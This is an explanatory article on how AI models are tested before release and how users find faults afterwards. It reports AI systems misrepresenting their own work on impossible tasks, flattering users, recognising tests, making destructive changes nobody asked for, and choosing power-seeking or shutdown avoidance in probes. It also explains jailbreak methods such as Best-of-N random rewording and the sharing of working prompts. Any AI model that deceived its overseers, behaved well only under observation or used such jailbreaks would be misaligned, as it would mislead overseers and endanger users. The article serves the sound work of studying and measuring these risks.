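# Testing AI models before release and what users find afterwards

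## What is tested before a model is released, and who searches it afterwards?

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, test each new model before releasing it. The testers include the developer's own staff, contractors, government institutes and invited outsiders. This pre-release testing ends at general availability, the day ordinary customers get the model. After that, anyone with an account can use it. A few people try to break it, while most want help with everyday tasks such as writing an email. Post-release search includes everything these users try, whether or not they are looking for faults.

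Hundreds of testers have weeks to examine a model before release, after which hundreds of millions of users can explore it for as long as they like. Users may well find faults that the testers missed, so a clean result before release may be worth less than it appears. How much less also depends on who is searching, what they want, and whether the developer can still act on what they find.

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, publishes a long safety report called a system card with its major models. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers a model released in August 2025, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers one released in September 2026. In both, OpenAI is reporting on its own work, but the cards include numbers and show what the testing consists of.

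### Before release

Capability tests measure what a model is able to do, whether or not it would normally do it. Developers worry most about abilities that could help somebody cause a great deal of harm, so they focus much of their attention on biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. For GPT-5, OpenAI used 350 held-back questions about fixing virology experiments, and a second set about laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes in them. Every model in the comparison scored above the median virologist on the first set but below the median scientist on the second. These scores are only indirect evidence of what OpenAI most wants to know, which is how much the model improves a person's chance of doing something harmful compared with the other tools available. This is called uplift. OpenAI switched on its stricter biological safeguards for GPT-5 as a precaution, though it acknowledged that it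 had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice.

A model does not show everything it can do on the first request. Testers have to draw out its abilities with better prompts, tools, surrounding software that lets it work through many steps, or further training. This is called elicitation, and refusals make it harder. On one set of 60 biology questions, Astra scored 63%, or 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, so its ability on that test lies somewhere between those scores. Elicitation also takes time. In one of Astra's hardest cybersecurity trials, the model worked for 29 hours, with up to 64 copies available to share the work, before it had a working attack on a web browser. The experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the browser's normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version.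 A team can run only a limited number of trials that long before a launch. In both cards, OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound.

Propensity is what a model tends to do in given conditions, as distinct from what it is able to do. To test GPT-5's propensity to deceive, OpenAI gave it coding tasks with an obstacle it could not overcome, such as missing network access, and counted how often it misrepresented what it had done. The rate was 17%, compared with 47% for an earlier model, o3. OpenAI also ran an automated monitor over a large set of conversations representative of real use, and it flagged deception in about 2.1% of GPT-5's responses. Because the rates for similar behaviour in the same model differed by a factor of eight, a propensity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which situations the testers chose.

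In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that the error rates in its main content-safety tests don't represent average traffic, because it built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. Six days after the launch, it revised the card to add that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which limits what its good behaviour in the test can show.

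In red teaming, authorised testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. Much of this work involves attacking safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop misuse. They include refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that flag or block harmful requests or outputs. Monitoring and account bans are also safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built on deep learning, and says it aims to make them hard to find.

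The toughest red teaming uses adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises based on how the defence responds. People do some of this by hand. For GPT-5, OpenAI recruited 25 testers with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security to see what help the model would give in planning violence. Two outside groups spent two weeks on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, hoping the model will follow them. They reported 47 findings, of which 10 were notable. OpenAI made some fixes before release and planned further work on other risks afterwards.

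Automated tools extend the testing that people do. Microsoft's red team had more than 70 of its own experts test GPT-5 for several weeks and used automated tools to scale the work up to almost a million adversarial conversations. One measured part of OpenAI's automated red teaming of Astra took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one of the specialised chips that run such models.

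Some outside experts test models both before and after release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes such testing by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, with access that no ordinary attacker would have, and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer, and also attacked it after release. It found two new vulnerabilities, which OpenAI fixed within one business day of the report.

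Some early testers use a model for real work instead of trying to break it. Nearly 200 partners did this with GPT-5.5 before its release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Their feedback is probably more useful for learning about everyday behaviour than about jailbreaks.

### What holds the testers back

Time limits how much testers can examine. AISI also assessed how well people could monitor Astra's reasoning, and OpenAI reports AISI's caveat that limited testing time restricted the depth of its analysis. AISI could not complete the part on Astra acting as an agent, meaning carrying out long tasks with tools.

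*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts past exercises into those with fewer than 100 people, 100 to 999, and 1,000 or more. It also separates expert red-teamers, domain experts and crowdworkers. A developer cannot easily have plenty of all three, because domain experts such as virologists have less time available than crowdworkers.

Secrecy also limits how many people can test a model before release, since giving it to a hundred thousand strangers would more or less amount to releasing it. Some of the test material is also dangerous in itself. OpenAI shares the details of its biological attack scenarios with a few trusted third parties but not with the public, so few people can check whether the scenarios are the right ones.

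The last constraint is that testers often work on something other than the finished product. Microsoft tested several checkpoints of GPT-5 (versions saved during development), and AISI worked partly on prototype safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that AISI's cyber results for the model do not necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get. The product can also change after release. Less than four weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI added an appendix to the card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. The original tests could hardly have covered everything people would do with these agents.

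### After release

Ordinary users are by far the largest group of searchers, and nearly all of them search by accident. They bring languages, moods, documents and half-formed questions that no test plan contains. Software developers are a smaller group but an especially important one, because they connect models to new tools and data, which brings out behavior that a chat window would not. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion* puts the number of developers building with OpenAI's products at four million.

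Hobbyist jailbreakers look for faults for fun or for status among their peers, and they tend to share what works. Security researchers do it for a living. Some report privately to the developer through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting faults, and others publish. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method* names three security firms, NeuralTrust, Tenable and SPLX, that tested GPT-5 soon after its release. At least three groups claimed to have jailbroken it within a day. Firms like these sell security products or services, so a striking result is also good advertising. Rival AI companies also have reason to probe a competitor's model, because they want to know how good it is and can benefit if its weaknesses are published.

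Safeguards exist to stop criminals and states that search released models for ways to misuse them. In June 2025, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted state-sponsored groups trying to use its tools for malware and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information), according to SC Media. For Astra's biological and chemical risks, OpenAI considers lone individuals, non-state groups, state programmes, insiders and autonomous AI agents. For cyber risks, it worries about people who split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces across several accounts, and about attackers who take over a trusted user's account.

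The public record of searches after release heavily overrepresents people who like to publish. Hobbyists and security firms want an audience, while a criminal with a working jailbreak has strong reason to keep it secret.

How much a developer can see and do after release depends on where the model runs. GPT-5 and Astra are hosted models, which run on servers the developer controls. Every request passes through those servers, so the developer can watch for misuse, patch a classifier quickly, ban an account or keep the riskiest functions for vetted customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists monitoring for misbehaviour by Astra itself as an additional layer of protection after launch. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, the numbers that training produces. OpenAI has also published open-weight models, the gpt-oss models of August 2025. Once people have copies,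 the developer cannot recall the model, patch every copy or see what people try. They can also train the model further, which may remove its refusals altogether.

### Hours and users

OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of red teaming for GPT-5 by over 400 external testers and experts. That is about twelve hours each, or somewhat under three years of full-time work for one person. OpenAI's accounts differ on what the figure covers. A spokesperson told SC Media that it covered internal and external work, and a later OpenAI post attaches the same number to biological safeguards alone. The system card, which is the fuller account, counts the hours across all the red-teaming campaigns.

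On the user side, OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a Russian wire report, ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). The company had claimed more than 900 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

If one user in a million spent an hour a week probing the model for faults, 1.2 billion users would put in 1,200 hours a week and match the whole red-teaming effort for GPT-5 in a little over four weeks. That user count and the red-teaming figure come from different years. With the 700 million weekly users that Digital Watch gives for August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, the total would be 700 hours a week, and users would match the effort in about seven weeks. The one-in-a-million rate is invented, and the result scales with it. At one in ten million, 1.2 billion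 users would need most of a year.

The sum leaves out nearly everything that makes an hour of searching useful. It counts an hour from a virologist the same as an hour from a bored student. It also counts repeated work, though a thousand people who paste in the same trick from the same forum have tried only one thing. The sum leaves out motive too. Someone who wants a rude poem will stop when they get it, whereas a paid tester keeps working through a list of topics that wouldn't interest a hobbyist. And because the sum includes only people's time, Microsoft's near-million conversations and Astra's 200,000 GPU-hours add very little to it, though attackers can automate their work too. The sum shows only that if testers have an advantage, it can't come from the number of hours people spend.

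### Three things that surface late

The imbalance in numbers between testers and users affects three kinds of post-launch discovery differently: ways past the safeguards, abilities that nobody had elicited, and bad behaviour in ordinary use.

The more people try to jailbreak a model, the more likely it is that someone will succeed. One success is enough, because others can copy the method without understanding it. How much harm a jailbreak can do depends on the model's capabilities, which testers may already have known before release. If a model is very poor at virology, jailbreaking it won't give users expert help with virology. If the model is hosted, the developer can also fix the weakness after learning of it.

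An ability that nobody had elicited is in one respect worse, because the developer chose its safeguards based on what it thought the model could do. Casual users, even in large numbers, are not obviously well placed to find one. Astra's browser attack took more than a day of continuous work with professional research tools, and nobody would have found it in an hour of chat. Discovery depends more on whether someone has expertise, money or surrounding software that the testers lacked. With an open-weight model, users may also uncover abilities by training it further.

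Models can behave badly in ordinary use, without an attacker. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, and the company rolled it back. Finding such failures depends mainly on the volume and variety of use, and very little on the skill of individual users. Some are rare enough for a modest sample to miss. OpenAI says, for example, that emotional dependence on its models is hard to measure partly because its prevalence appears to be low. When models act as agents, the failures can be more concrete, such as destructive changes that the user never asked for. OpenAI now monitors customers' use of Astra for such changes, but it warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

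## How much more can millions of attempts find than a small team's tests?

If a model fails once in a million attempts, testers will probably miss the failure and users will almost certainly run into it. The size of this difference is easy to calculate if every attempt has the same chance of failure and no attempt affects another. People who use or attack a chatbot don't satisfy either assumption very well, but the calculation is a useful first step because it shows the effect of the number of attempts alone.

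### Independent attempts

Call the chance of failure in one attempt p. The chance that one attempt goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n attempts in a row go well is (1 − p)^n. So the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the probability p of a failure is one in a million per attempt. Testers who make 100,000 attempts have about a 9.5% chance of seeing the failure. Users who later make 100 million attempts will see it about 100 times, because the average number of failures is the number of attempts times p. The testers would have needed about three million attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

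*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The model will produce one harmful output a day on average. Some days will have several and others none, so the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the more general point that public use will bring out events that developers had almost no chance of observing in tests.

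In practice, testers don't know p. They may know only that n attempts produced no failures, and want to know how large p could still be. The usual approach is to find the p at which n attempts would produce no failures only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Testers can then say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than about 3/n.

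After 100,000 attempts without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. At that rate, 100 million later attempts would produce 3,000 failures. If users make R times as many attempts as the testers did, there could still be about 3R failures after a clean test. To bring that number down to one, the testers would have to make three times as many attempts as all the users combined. The true rate may be far below 3 in 100,000, or zero, but the clean result can't establish that.

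The rule of three deals with one kind of failure that nobody has seen. Testers usually find many kinds of failure and want to know how much they have missed. A simple tally can't show this because it divides all the probability among things already observed and leaves none for the rest, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines their solution, now called the Good-Turing estimate, as the fraction of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once. This fraction is approximately the chance that the next observation will be something new.

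Suppose 20,000 attempts produce 400 failures, and 60 of those failures are the only examples of their kind. The next failure has about a 15% chance (60 out of 400) of being a new kind, and the next attempt has about a 0.3% chance (60 out of 20,000) of revealing one. If every kind had turned up many times, more testing of the same sort would probably reveal few new kinds. Geneticists use the same reasoning to decide how many more genomes to sequence, and software engineers have related formulas for finding faults in programs.

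The estimate depends on how finely the testers sort failures into kinds, since any two failures look different if you describe them in enough detail. It also doesn't measure how serious the next new kind will be. It applies only to the next attempt and doesn't hold across the next 100 million, because new kinds become harder to find as people discover more of them. If the testers found no failures at all, the estimate for new failures is zero, and the rule of three is less misleading.

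### Forecasting from near misses

Every clean attempt counts the same under the rule of three, although some come much closer to failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses to forecast failures in a much larger deployment. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a single answer to it shows a given behaviour. Testers who take one answer per query see only a pass or a fail, whereas the elicitation probability can distinguish a query that almost never fails from one that fails one time in a hundred.

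A few queries with high elicitation probabilities often account for most of the risk. If 999 out of 1,000 queries each have a one-in-a-billion chance of eliciting a harmful answer and the remaining one has a one-in-a-hundred chance, that single query contributes about ten thousand times as much risk as all the others together. The total risk therefore often depends mainly on how high the highest elicitation probability gets as the number of queries grows. In 100 queries, the highest will be around the level that only the top 1% of queries reach. In 100,000 queries, it will be around the level that only the top 0.001% reach. A test with 1,000 queries can measure the first level but not the second.

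To estimate the second, Jones and colleagues use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the largest values tend towards one of three standard shapes. The researchers assume the Gumbel distribution, which is one of the three. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. If the Gumbel assumption is right, the highest score rises by about the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so plotting it against the logarithm of the number of queries gives a roughly straight line. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

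Suppose, as an invented example, that one query in 100 scores at least −2.5 and one in 1,000 scores at least −2.0. These scores correspond to elicitation probabilities of about 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 1,600. If the line continues to rise by 0.5 for each factor of ten, one query in 10,000 will score at least −1.5 and one in 100,000 at least −1.0, which correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 90 and 1 in 15. None of the test queries came close to eliciting the behavior reliably, but the forecast is that a deployment of 100,000 queries will contain one that elicits it about once in 15 tries.

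Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information. They had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries for each of 19 chemical and biological subjects. They made forecasts from small samples of these queries and checked the forecasts against much larger samples. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them. The researchers compared the method with a simpler forecast that assumes the scores follow a bell curve. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

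| What they forecast | Meaning | Error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among all the queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one failure if every query gets one answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The method clearly beats the baseline, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by an average factor of at least about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even a huge relative error could be small in absolute terms. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, and 34% of the method's forecasts were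 too low, compared with 72% of the baseline's.

Larger tests improved the forecasts. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk in 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. They also found that the aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was especially dangerous, because many small chances add up.

For most of this work, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a telltale word anywhere in the answer. The average error in the worst-query forecast was much smaller, at 0.17 powers of ten. Three times out of four, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would pass 50%.

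They also tested the method on a model's propensity to make bad choices. They generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, of the kind a business might give a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and moving its own parameters elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, against 12 for the baseline. But on questions where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, the errors were 14 points for the method and 18 for the baseline. The method's advantage was therefore smaller in the cases where a developer would need a forecast.

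In these experiments, the simulated deployment was at most about a thousand times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues think the method could be extended to billions of queries, since that is only a little further on a logarithmic scale. They didn't check this, because it would have meant generating millions or billions of queries.

### How the forecasts have held up

A line through the ten highest scores is only useful if the rarest queries continue the same pattern. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example where they don't. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test with a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while a deployment with ten billion will contain about a hundred. If nothing in the test resembles those prompts, the highest scores will come from other kinds of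 prompts and the line will be too low.

They tested the forecasts on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For eleven open-weight models, they forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for every model. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the true probability was between 5 and 246 times higher than forecast. Model size made no consistent difference.

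This test was harsher than the original ones because Schwarzer and Niekum used only 44 prompts for each forecast. It also measured offensive first words, which are very different from instructions for a weapon. When they used 5,000 test prompts and other measures, such as the answer's length or toxicity, the forecasts were more often too high on average, so the method doesn't always err in the same direction. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute the errors partly to chance in which prompts end up in the test and partly to tails that curve where the method assumes a straight line. More test prompts can reduce both problems. But if a model's behaviour on common prompts gives little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no formula can forecast the rare behaviour that the test missed.

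Their solution is to train the model so that its worst failures lie closer to the line, which makes the same simple forecast more accurate. This training reduced the squared error by factors of 14 and about 60 in two artificial settings, and by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts.

Angell and colleagues address a different weakness, the use of one fixed sentence to represent every harmful answer. They sample from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and correct for how much more often it misbehaves than the original. This let them estimate the chance of any harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they used the estimates to predict accurately the worst-case risk on queries they had held back. The test was fairly easy, though, because they had only a little over twice as many held-back queries as test queries, and all of them were rewordings of the same 309 requests.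 *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also proposes more precise estimates for individual events as an input to the forecasts. Better inputs should reduce the noise, but they can't make up for kinds of query that the test never included.

### Persistence against one request

Jones and colleagues ask what happens as the number of different queries grows. An attacker may instead want one particular answer and keep asking for it. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, automated this by sending randomly altered versions of a harmful request until the model complied. Of 159 requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% when each was sent once, unaltered. It complied with 41% after 100 altered attempts per request, and with 78% after 10,000. GPT-4o complied with half of the requests after 100 attempts per request, which cost $9 in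 total.

These models are old now, but the work is still important for the pattern it found. If S is the share of requests that the attacker has broken after N attempts on each, then approximately:

−log S = a × N^(−b)

The researchers fitted the constants a and b to the data. The formula is a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the left-hand side by the same factor. Hughes and colleagues used only the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the success rate after as many as 10,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be easiest to break.

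For a single request with a fixed chance of success per attempt, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as in the formula at the start. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the power law comes from averaging over requests of very different difficulty. The easy requests succeed early, and those that remain have smaller and smaller chances of success, so overall progress slows down.

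Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this explanation into a forecasting method. They estimate how the chances of success vary across requests and derive the power law from this variation. If the exponent is 0.4, for example, ten times as many attempts leave about 40% of the remaining requests unbroken. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. They also found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, one automated attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A test that allows one attempt per request could therefore rank attacks, or the defences against them, in the wrong order.

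Researchers still disagree about what happens after very many attempts. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that a weak attack follows a power law while a strong one reduces the remaining failures exponentially, and reports experiments on four models that fit this. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law, and suggests that the switch to exponential progress may come from the datasets' limited number of requests. That seems arithmetically plausible to me, because any finite list has a hardest request, and once only that one is left, the chance that every attempt at it has failed falls exponentially.

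### Where the formulas break

Real attackers' attempts aren't independent, because people learn from the ones that fail. If an attack works only when the attacker gets six choices right, with ten options for each, a blind guess has a one-in-a-million chance of working, but someone who can tell whether each choice was right needs at most 60 attempts. Models seldom give such clear feedback, but a partial refusal can still show an attacker what to change. Jones and colleagues considered only attackers who don't adapt, and Hughes and colleagues altered their requests at random, so neither set of results covers this advantage. Testers can adapt too, so adapting gives more of an advantage to skilled and patient people than to the larger group.

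Users also share what they find. If p is one in a million, 1,000 people working separately will each need about a million attempts to find a jailbreak, but if they share, one success can serve them all. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, they got a harmful answer only about 20% of the time, but at that rate someone with a copy needs just five attempts on average. Failures in ordinary use, such as a bad medical answer, don't spread from one user to others in this way, so n × p is a better guide to the harm they cause.

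Users are less likely to find a failure when many of their attempts are duplicates. Suppose their 100 million attempts are really 100,000 different attempts, each repeated 1,000 times, and the model always responds to the same attempt in the same way. The average number of failures is still 100, because an attempt that fails once fails all 1,000 times. But the chance that users see any failure falls from near certainty to 9.5%, the same as for testers who made 100,000 different attempts.

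Repeating a request can reveal new failures because the model's answers vary. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models without any jailbreak. When the researchers took only the most likely response, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The value of repeating a request depends on how random the responses are, and *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct responses to check that repeated attempts differ.

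Testers have the same problem with their own numbers. If a team generates 100,000 prompts from 500 templates, and the prompts from each template all succeed or fail together, it has in effect made only 500 attempts. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.6%, which is 200 times higher than the limit for 100,000 independent attempts. Likewise, how much Microsoft could find in its almost one million automated conversations with GPT-5 depends on how different those conversations were.

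Good testers also concentrate on the places where they expect trouble, so they may find in an afternoon what random sampling would miss in a year. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes the disadvantage: a targeted search can show where and how a model fails, but not how probable that failure is in use. OpenAI's simulations of deployment do estimate how common a behaviour is, but the estimates are less precise for rarer behaviours.

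All of the forecasts also depend on later queries resembling those in the test. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values may change if the mix of requests does. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the effect in a game where users try to extract a password from a model. When they made forecasts from only the mildest kind of prompt and checked them against harsher kinds, the typical error grew from a factor of about 60 to about 5,000, and 67 of the 70 forecasts were too low. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it a better attack, and some rewordings still changed the chance of a harmful answer by several powers of ten.

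## What does ordinary software show about faults found after release?

Software companies were releasing products with undiscovered faults long before AI companies were, and a few of them kept good records. The best-known record comes from IBM. Ed Adams went through every failure report for nine of the company's most widely used products over several years, traced each failure to its origin, and published the results in 1984. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, reprint his data, which group the faults by how long one user would have to run the software, on average, before meeting them. The averages across the nine products were:

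| Average time for one user to meet the fault | Share of all faults | Share of the failures a typical user sees |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A third of the faults would each affect a given user about once in 5,000 years. A test laboratory running the software normally on ten machines would take 500 years, on average, to encounter any particular one of these faults. If 10,000 customers run the software, one of them will encounter it about every six months.

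A company that wants to keep its customers' machines running can prevent most failures by fixing a small share of the faults. The two most frequent classes in the table contain only 1.4% of the faults but cause 53.7% of the failures. Cobb and Mills therefore recommend drawing tests at random from the ways people are expected to use the software. They calculate that such tests lengthen the time between failures 21 times as effectively as tests designed to cover every path through the program.

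Rare faults matter much more in attacks than in ordinary use. Someone who finds a fault that would occur on average once in 5,000 years of ordinary use can trigger it on purpose. The two rarest classes cause only 2.9% of ordinary failures but contain 61.6% of the faults that an attacker might find.

A post to a system-safety mailing list, *What do we know about software reliability?*, warns that Adams's data set is tiny. But it is one of the few public data sets that include how much people used the software, which IBM knew because it charged by machine usage. Most later data sets record only the faults, not how much use it took to reveal them.

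### Why reliability grows slowly

If a fault makes a random test fail with probability E, the chance that it survives t tests is about e^(−Et), which shrinks exponentially. But the overall failure rate of a large program falls much more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/t. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability*, explain how the fast declines of single faults add up to a slow decline for the whole program.

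After t tests, a fault with failure probability E contributes E × e^(−Et) to the overall failure rate. This contribution is largest when E is about 1/t. Testers have probably already found much more frequent faults, and much rarer ones hardly ever cause a failure. As testing continues, rarer faults become the main cause of failures. If the faults are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 as between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, the contributions add up to k/t. Brady and colleagues found that Adams's data fit this pattern well for the rarer faults.

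Suppose k is 100 and each test takes an hour. After 1,000 hours of testing, the program fails about once every 10 hours, and after 10,000 hours about once every 100. Each tenfold increase in testing removes about 230 faults (k times the natural logarithm of 10). If users then run the program for a thousand times as long as the testers did, and the developer fixes every fault as it appears, they will find about 690 more faults. If the developer fixes nothing, they will see about 100,000 failures. The number of different faults found therefore grows much more slowly than the time spent running the program, while the number of failures grows in proportion to that time if nobody fixes the faults.

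The result depends on several assumptions. The program must have enough faults for statistics to apply, the tests must be random, and the fault behind every failure must be removed. There must also be many more tests than initial faults, but far fewer than the number of possible inputs. Under these conditions, a program needs at least 10,000 hours of testing to run for 10,000 hours between failures. Brady and colleagues argue that this is the best a developer can expect, and that reliability will usually be lower.

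Testers concentrate on what they know or expect people to use, so real tests aren't random. Brady and colleagues conclude that a team can then learn very little from its measurements about how the program will behave for customers who use it differently. In their experience, a team quickly stops finding much, but another tester who is given the program often soon finds several important bugs. They suggest having different testers work in parallel, since each will then find bugs more often than if they worked one after another.

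The number of faults that testers find can also mislead. In *Software metrics*, Fenton and Neil (1999) report on two releases of a commercial system with hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults found before release were in modules that showed almost no faults in operation. Testers had probably examined those modules thoroughly and hardly touched some of the ones that failed later, but Fenton and Neil had no record of testing effort and couldn't confirm this. If they are right, a long list of findings in one area of a red-teaming report may be more reassuring than a short list in another, provided the developer fixed what the testers found.

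### One attacker against a large team

The same arithmetic can help a lone attacker. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson imagines a large product, such as Windows 2000, with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours of testing a year.

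If a program has a million bugs that each appear once in a billion hours, a tester will find one about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy will find about one in his first year. Anderson writes that Brian will find 100,000, with only a 10% chance that Paddy's bug is among them. But the paper gives Brian ten million hours of testing, which would find about 10,000 bugs and leave a 1% chance that Paddy's is among them. The printed results would need 100 million hours. The corrected figures strengthen Anderson's point, because Brian is even less likely to have found Paddy's bug.

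Brian searches 10,000 times as much as Paddy but probably still misses the one bug Paddy has found, because his chance of having found it depends on the share of all bugs he has found. If that share is 1%, he has about a 1% chance of knowing Paddy's bug. Even if he searched for 100 million hours a year, he would have about a 63% chance of knowing any particular bug after ten years. Paddy would have found about ten bugs by then, and the chance that Brian knew all of them would be about 1%.

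The example depends heavily on the assumption that all the bugs are equally hard to find. In Adams's data they differ enormously, so both sides would tend to find the easier ones first, and Brian would already have fixed many of the bugs that Paddy could find. Under the k/t rule, Brian's 10 million hours of testing leave a failure rate of k/10,000,000 per hour, so Paddy finds k/10,000 bugs on average in his 1,000 hours. If k is 10,000, Paddy still finds about one. If k is 100, he has only about a 1% chance of finding any. In a later paper, Anderson puts the number of vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker can exploit) at dozens to low hundreds per product, which suggests a k much closer to 100. A lone attacker can therefore beat a huge testing effort only if there are very many faults that are about equally hard to find.

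Anderson discusses several ways to reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs 100 volunteers, or a grey market in which attackers swap the bugs they find, but he still needs far fewer people than Brian. A single change may also remove many related bugs. If half the security bugs are stack overflows, a common kind of memory error, a new compiler might eliminate all of them. The developer can also make the security-critical part of the system small enough to check thoroughly. Anderson thought this unlikely for mass-market software, because it would make work harder for the programmers whom platform companies want to attract.

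### When attackers and defenders gain alike

Making software easier to inspect helps both attackers and defenders find its faults. Anderson shows in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that the two effects can cancel out.

Suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug take five times as long to find, and that testers and attackers both work without it. The testers then do only a fifth as much effective testing and leave more of the easier bugs behind. These extra bugs exactly offset the attackers' added difficulty, so attackers find bugs at the same rate as if everyone had the source code.

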